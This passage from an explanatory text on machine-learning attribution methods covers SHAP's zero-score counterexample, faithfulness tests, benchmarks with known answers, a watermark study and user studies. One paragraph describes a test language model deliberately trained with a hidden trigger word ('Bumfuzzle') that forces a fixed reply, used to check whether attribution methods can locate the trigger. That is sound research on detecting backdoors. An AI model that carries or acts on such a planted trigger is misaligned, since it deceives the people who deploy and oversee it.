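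Their main counterexample has two features whose values always lie on a ring. The function clearly varies with feature 1 on the ring, but the interventional SHAP value of feature 1 is zero everywhere on it. They found the function with a linear program, a method for optimising under linear constraints, which works because SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs. They constrained feature 1's SHAP value to be zero everywhere on the ring and maximised the difference between two outputs whose inputs differed only in feature 1.

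A smaller case of the same kind can be checked by hand. Feature 1 is −1, 0 or 1, feature 2 is 0 or 1, and the function is f = x₁(1 − 4x₂). Only three of the six combinations occur in the data:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Share of data | Output | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 25% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
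| 1 | 1 | None | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | None | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On every real input, the output equals feature 1, yet feature 1 always scores zero and feature 2 gets all the credit. At (1, 0), for example, the average output with no features known is 0. If only feature 1 is known, half of the values filled in for feature 2 produce the impossible input (1, 1), where the output is −3. The average falls to −1, so feature 1 gets −1 when it is added first. When it is added second, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and the two credits cancel. An analyst who deleted feature 1 could not tell an output of 1 from an output of −1 using feature 2 alone.

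The scores in the last three rows show the dependence. Such combinations belong to what Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the extended support, the set of all inputs in which each column takes a value that occurs somewhere in that column. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the function does not depend on the feature there.

With two features, the proof takes only a few lines. If feature 1 scores zero everywhere, the Shapley formula gives

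f(x₁, x₂) = v({2}) + v(∅) − v({1})

where v({1}) depends only on x₁, and v({2}) only on x₂. Averaging both sides over the values of feature 2 turns the left side into v({1}). The right side becomes a constant minus v({1}), so v({1}) must itself be constant. Nothing on the right side of the original equation then changes with x₁, so the function doesn't depend on it. The averaging step needs the equation to hold for every combination of the two features, which is why zeros on the real data alone are not enough. For more features, the proof uses Lie algebras, which describe operations whose order matters.

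The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently, then run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table and average the absolute scores as usual. The shuffled table is a sample from the extended support. In the small example, this raises the mean absolute score of feature 1 from 0 to 0.5. The procedure resembles permutation importance but shuffles all the columns at once and doesn't require outcomes.

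Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a version for small ones. If the function's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the extended data is at most ε, some function without that feature matches the original with an average squared error below

d² × ε

A similar bound applies to KernelSHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error. This bound holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly.

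The bound is weak for tables with many columns. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(4d²), which is 0.01 for five columns and about 0.0006 for 20. The error is also an average over the shuffled data, so if real inputs make up a small part of that data, the error on them could be much larger.

Shuffling prevents an analyst from discarding a feature that the model depends on, but it can also lead the analyst to keep an unnecessary one. In the small example, the output always equals feature 1 on real inputs, so feature 2 is unnecessary there, yet its mean absolute score is 0.5 with or without shuffling. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their procedure as a correction for people who already use average SHAP values to eliminate features. They do not recommend it as a first choice, since better methods exist.

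## Testing whether the scores describe the model

Attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction, and the scores alone do not show which set to believe. Researchers therefore test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model does. In most tests, they remove features and compare the change in the model's output with the scores. In others, they retrain the model, randomize its weights, or use a model whose workings they already know.

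### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024). They interviewed data scientists about conflicting explanations and compared common methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, on tabular, text and image data. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

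Several of their measures compare the top k features of two vectors. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two vectors have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features with the same rank, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. For example, the refused loan applicant had one vector relative to all applicants and another relative to applicants just above the cutoff. The top two features by magnitude are debt ratio and credit history, in that order, in both vectors, but the third is income in one and missed payments in the other. All three measures equal 1 for k = 2 and ⅔ for k = 3.

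Both loan vectors are correct, so disagreement does not prove that either method has failed. Koenen and Wright's simulations support the view that methods disagree because some measure sensitivity and others contribution, and those that measure contribution may use different baselines. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) offer a related explanation, that many methods fit a simple function to the model but do so over different neighbourhoods of the input. No method can give the best fit in every neighbourhood. Faithfulness tests do not settle the matter because they disagree with one another.

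### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features in order, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts from a baseline, such as a blurred copy of the input image, and restores features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly and a larger area is better.

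A common variant reports the average fall in the output over the first L removals:

average fall = [ Σ from k = 0 to L of ( s(x) − s(x without its top k features) ) ] / (L + 1)

Here s(x) is the model's score for the class it originally predicted, and that class stays the same throughout the test. In the earlier two-feature example, removing feature 1 first gives outputs of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, an average fall of 0.43. Removing feature 2 first gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, an average fall of 0.37. Methods that rank feature 1 higher therefore do better on this test.

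The test uses only the order of the scores, so LIME's scores of 0.50 and 0.30 get the same results as the Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.25, and scores of 0.9 and 0.001 would too. The results also depend on what replaces the removed features. Oliva and Lago-Fernández note that blurring pixels and covering them with a constant colour can lead to different results, because sharp artificial edges may change the model's response.

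### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues (2020) introduced two tests for a subset of words R, which also work for other features:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(R removed)

A good choice of features has a low sufficiency value, because the features nearly preserve the output by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness value, because the output falls without them.

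In an additive model, the two tests always rank subsets alike. Keeping only R loses the contributions of all the other features, and removing R loses the contributions of R. Together these are all the contributions, so

sufficiency + comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(baseline)

The right side is the same for every subset, so a subset with higher comprehensiveness must have a lower, and therefore better, sufficiency value. For the loan refusal, s is the credit score with its sign reversed, since a lower credit score supports refusal. Debt ratio and income together have a comprehensiveness of 0.35 and a sufficiency of −0.10. Debt ratio and credit history together have a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.15. The two values sum to 0.25 for each subset. The negative sufficiency means that debt ratio and income alone support refusal more strongly than the full application does.

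The tests diverge when features interact. Suppose that two features are present, the output is 1, and the baseline output is 0:

| Model | Chosen subset | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | One feature | 0 | 0 |
| Both features are needed | One feature | 1 | 1 |
| Either of these models | Both features | 0 | 1 |

If either of two features is enough, keeping just one preserves the output, and removing just one changes nothing. If both are needed, the output is 0 whether you remove one feature or keep only that one.

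In a model that combines the two cases, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two subsets in opposite orders. Suppose the model outputs 0.5 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, and adds 0.5 if features 3 and 4 are both present. For an input with all four features, {1} has a sufficiency of 0.5 and a comprehensiveness of 0, while {3} has a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.5. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so sufficiency favours {1}, while comprehensiveness, where higher scores are better, favours {3}.

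Combining the tests does not remove the need to choose between them. At each of their percentile splits, Oliva and Lago-Fernández subtract the model's performance without the highest-ranked features from its performance without the lowest-ranked ones. If the class score replaces dataset performance, this difference is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. It is −0.5 for both {1} and {3}, so they get the same rating although they fail in different ways.

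### Infidelity

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It changes the input by a random amount I, uses the scores to predict the change in output, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = average of ( φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

The product φ · I multiplies each score by the change in its feature and adds up the results. Scores that measure whole contributions must therefore be divided by the feature's distance from the baseline before taking the product. In the two-feature example, each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, so the division doesn't change the scores.

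The distribution of I can determine which method has the lower infidelity. If I removes one feature at a time, the single-removal scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have an infidelity of 0, and the Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.25 have an infidelity of 0.0225. If I always removes both features, the output falls by 0.7. The Shapley values sum to 0.7, for an infidelity of 0, and the single-removal scores sum to 1.0, for an infidelity of 0.09.

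Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each prefer a different vector. Its output is 20 with all features present, and adding a feature never lowers it. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, and the other tests use each vector's two highest-scoring features:

| Attribution vector | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
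|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first vector gives the exact effect of removing each feature separately. But keeping only its top two features leaves an output of 1 out of 20, because feature 1 has a large effect only in combination with others.

### Why the tests disagree

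Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness test into three components:

- **The comparisons:** which altered inputs the test uses, such as inputs without the top features or inputs with only those features.
- **The assessment:** which response counts as good. This may be a large change in output, a small one, or one that matches a prediction from the scores.
- **The aggregation:** how the test combines the results, for example as an average or a correlation.

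They describe eight published tests in these terms. Comprehensiveness and the average fall in a deletion curve use the same assessment and aggregation and differ only in their comparisons. Comprehensiveness removes one chosen subset, while the deletion curve removes a series of growing subsets.

Shanklin and colleagues think the tests disagree because the general requirement is incomplete. An explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but the requirement does not specify which claim a list of features makes. They do not think the tests rest on rival ideas of faithfulness, since all eight use the model's responses to evaluate an explanation. They also reject measurement error as the cause, because the formulas define different quantities even when calculated exactly. More accurate measurement would therefore not make the tests agree.

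They argue that three things can justify a choice of test: the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain, the rules that govern its use, and the purpose it serves. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier would fail without a hospital label has reason to test comprehensiveness, which involves removing the label. Someone who wants a short passage that supports a classification by itself has reason to test sufficiency.

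An explanation can still fail once an analyst has fixed the claim and the test, so this account does not make every explanation faithful under some reading. But the considerations may not settle every choice, such as how to treat interactions in the notices that lenders send to refused applicants. For these notices, Shanklin and colleagues examine only the comparisons in detail and leave the other two components for later work.

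### Removing features and retraining

Removing pixels, like removing edges from a graph, can produce inputs unlike the training data. ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, addresses this in four steps:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with an average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
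4. Repeat the procedure with randomly chosen pixels and compare the losses in accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, identified pixels no more useful than random ones. Some variants that combine scores from many noisy copies of an image did better.

As with retraining on graphs, the result measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain, which can differ from what the original network used. If two columns are always equal and a model reads only the first, retraining without that column does not reduce accuracy, so an attribution that correctly gives it all the credit appears worthless. The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the label. If a method always blanks out the outline of a cat, a new network may recognise the blank shape. Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR from their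 framework because it changes the model instead of testing a fixed one.

### Randomising the weights

An attribution that describes a trained network should change if someone replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by randomizing the weights layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and comparing the heat maps before and after. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

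Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided backpropagation, which sends back only positive signals, still produced similar maps after the researchers randomised the higher layers. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Such a map can look convincing because it outlines the object, but the outline comes from the photograph rather than from what the classifier learned.

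Passing the test is a minimum requirement. A method that multiplied all the weights together and generated random noise from the product would pass, because its map would change with the weights. A method that does depend on the weights can also produce maps that partly resemble each other when the weights change. Gradient × input gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero whatever the weights are, so some of the picture's outline may remain visible even when the gradients have changed completely.

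### Models with known answers

Researchers can avoid guessing how a network works by building it themselves. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs small networks with artificial data to test one kind of behaviour at a time. In the simplest network, the output is a weighted sum. In another, a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of a number, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring after a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug. In a third, features interact, so that the weight of a number depends on a yes-or-no feature.

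The table shows the average squared difference (lower is better) between each method's scores and the expected ones, using 1,000 test inputs in each of five repetitions.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | All features must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
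| Shapley values, sampled orders | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME, without feature selection | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

Every method in the table handled the weighted sum, but none was best on all the other cases. Lee and colleagues say the network's ReLUs cause the gradient methods' errors on cancelling features. The cancelling feature switches off a hidden unit, so no gradient passes through that unit and both features score zero.

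The benchmark's expected scores depend on a convention as well as on the network. Suppose a number x has a weight of 1 when a feature c is 0 and a weight of 3 when c is 1. At x = 1 and c = 1, with a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 3. The benchmark first resets x, which removes all 3, and then resets c, which changes nothing, so the expected scores are 3 for x and 0 for c. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives 2 and 1. The benchmark rates it lower for dividing the joint effect, although neither division is the only correct one.

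Lee and colleagues attribute the errors of KernelSHAP and LIME to their use of linear surrogates for nonlinear models. This explanation is doubtful for KernelSHAP, because its regression gives exact Shapley values for any model if it includes every mask. KernelSHAP and the sampled orders estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between them probably comes from sampling error.

Tests with known answers can also expose software faults. In one test, some features added the same amount to every class's logit, so they could not affect the probabilities. The Captum library's version of DeepLIFT still gave them large scores, with an average squared score of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied to probabilities instead of logits. Applying it to logits reduced the error to zero.

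One test on text used a small language model trained to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". For the version trained to react most reliably, removing one word at a time got the maximum score of 1.00 for locating the trigger, while sampled Shapley values scored 0.67 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. Single-word removal suits a reply that depends on one word, so this ranking may not hold when several words matter together. In a version that kept more of the original model's general ability, no method scored above 0.08.

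### Birds, outlines and a table

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get their known answers by removing parts from a trained model's input. They use computer-generated images of birds whose classes depend on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The true importance of a part is the model's output for the whole bird minus its output for the bird without that part. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered birds resemble images the model was trained on.

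They turn these images into black-and-white silhouettes of 47 classes. For time series, they follow the outline of each silhouette and record its distance from the centre, which gives a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. For tables, they use three features with values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The true importance of a feature is the change in the model's output when that feature falls by one step.

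The main measure, similarity, adds up the smaller of the expected and actual importance for each feature. A perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, absolute value | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

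The framework also includes LORE, a rule-based method that scored 0.784 on the table, and two versions of a SHAP method for time series that scored 0.386 and 0.424.

The silhouette results do not establish an order among the methods because similarity varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 for the three gradient-based methods. On a different measure, which tests whether high scores fall on relevant pixels, LIME was best at 0.93, and the gradient scored 0.50, no better than chance. LIME separated the bird from its background well because it scored whole superpixels, but the low similarity suggests it did not divide the importance correctly among the parts.

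The gradient's near-perfect result on the table largely follows from the definition of the truth. A feature's effect over a step of 0.01 is almost exactly its slope times 0.01. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP instead measured contributions relative to zero. The labels in this task come from a weighted sum of sine functions, in which the two quantities can differ greatly:

| Feature | Value | Contribution relative to zero | Slope |
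|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Feature 1 contributes about 25 times as much to the sum as feature 3, but a small change in feature 3 has a larger effect. The test measures sensitivity, so it would rate a correct contribution score poorly.

KernelSHAP's very low score on time series may also have arisen because the method treated every point in the sequence as a separate feature, although removing a wing changes a whole stretch of neighbouring points. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add that their limited choice of background data could have made its scores worse.

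### The watermark study

An earlier example, in which a heat map highlighted a source tag on horse photographs, is often taken as evidence that attributions reveal what a classifier has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this reading with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the collection:

- **Informative watermark:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
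- **Uninformative watermark:** half of each class had it.
- **No watermark.**

The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, was 0.92 on similar test images. It fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 in both tests.

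Clark and colleagues then explained each network's output for test photographs with and without the watermark. They used deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each heat map, they divided the average absolute score in the watermark area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was usually about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever version of the data the network had been trained on.

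Across all three groups of networks, the presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. When Clark and colleagues compared only the networks trained on informative and uninformative watermarks, the type of training accounted for 2% to 3% of the variation. An edge detector that used no network produced similar maps.

Inverting the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But ε-LRP and the gradient-based version of SHAP then gave the watermark area lower scores when the watermark was present, and Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three groups. These methods therefore responded to the size of the numbers that encode the pixels. Deconvolution and αβ-LRP still gave the watermark higher scores, which suggests that they responded more to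 its edges. In a second experiment, with photographs of animals and vehicles, brightening a whole image raised the importance of its lightness values for every method except deconvolution.

These results are strong evidence that a bright patch in such a heat map is not enough to show that a network has learned a shortcut. They are weaker evidence that the patch is unfaithful. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.87 when half of each class had a watermark, so the unfamiliar pattern affected their outputs, and a faithful method should give it some of the attribution. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark may also have used its pixels to correct the parts of the picture underneath, as with a suppressor variable.

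The study used one standard type of convolutional network and the methods' default settings. Clark and colleagues also took the absolute values of the scores, which removed any indication that the watermark pushed some networks towards "dog". Signed scores might have separated the groups better.

Training had a larger effect in the image tests in XAI-Units. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds and trained networks either on balanced data or on data in which the background was informative because certain shapes usually appeared with certain backgrounds. For convolutional networks, Integrated Gradients placed 95% of the total absolute score on or just around the shape after balanced training, but only 53% after training with informative backgrounds. For image transformers, the figures were 68% and 49%. The 53% figure varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation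 of 22 percentage points.

The two studies are compatible because attributions can shift when a network comes to rely on the whole background instead of the object, and still fail to show whether a conspicuous mark was informative. In the horse example, the heat map showed the researchers where to look, but editing the photographs gave better evidence.

### What people can do with attributions

An explanation can be faithful to the model without being useful. A correct list of 10,000 pixel scores may not help anyone predict what the model will do next. Unfaithful explanations can still help people with a task. For example, a heat map that always outlines the animal could help a person find it in a cluttered photograph, even if the classifier relied on the snow in the background.

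Agreement with human judgement measures neither property directly. Oliva and Lago-Fernández's validation, which they call human-centred, compares attributions with a list of words that people had rated as positive or negative, and with regions that people had marked in photographs. They report that methods that scored better on their performance test also agreed more closely with these judgements. Nobody in this comparison used an attribution to make a decision. If a model relies on a spurious word, an accurate attribution should disagree with the list.

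User studies give people a task and compare their results with and without explanations. In the wolf and husky experiment, explanations made participants less likely to trust a flawed classifier. However, the researchers had designed the flaw to be easy to recognise, and there were few participants.

A larger 2021 study by Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen, *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, asked people to judge an image classifier's answers with different kinds of help. Heat maps helped no more than similar photographs from the training data. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heat maps did worse than the classifier alone. The heat maps' automatic scores also poorly predicted how well people performed with them, so a developer who wants explanations to improve people's decisions has to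 test those decisions directly.
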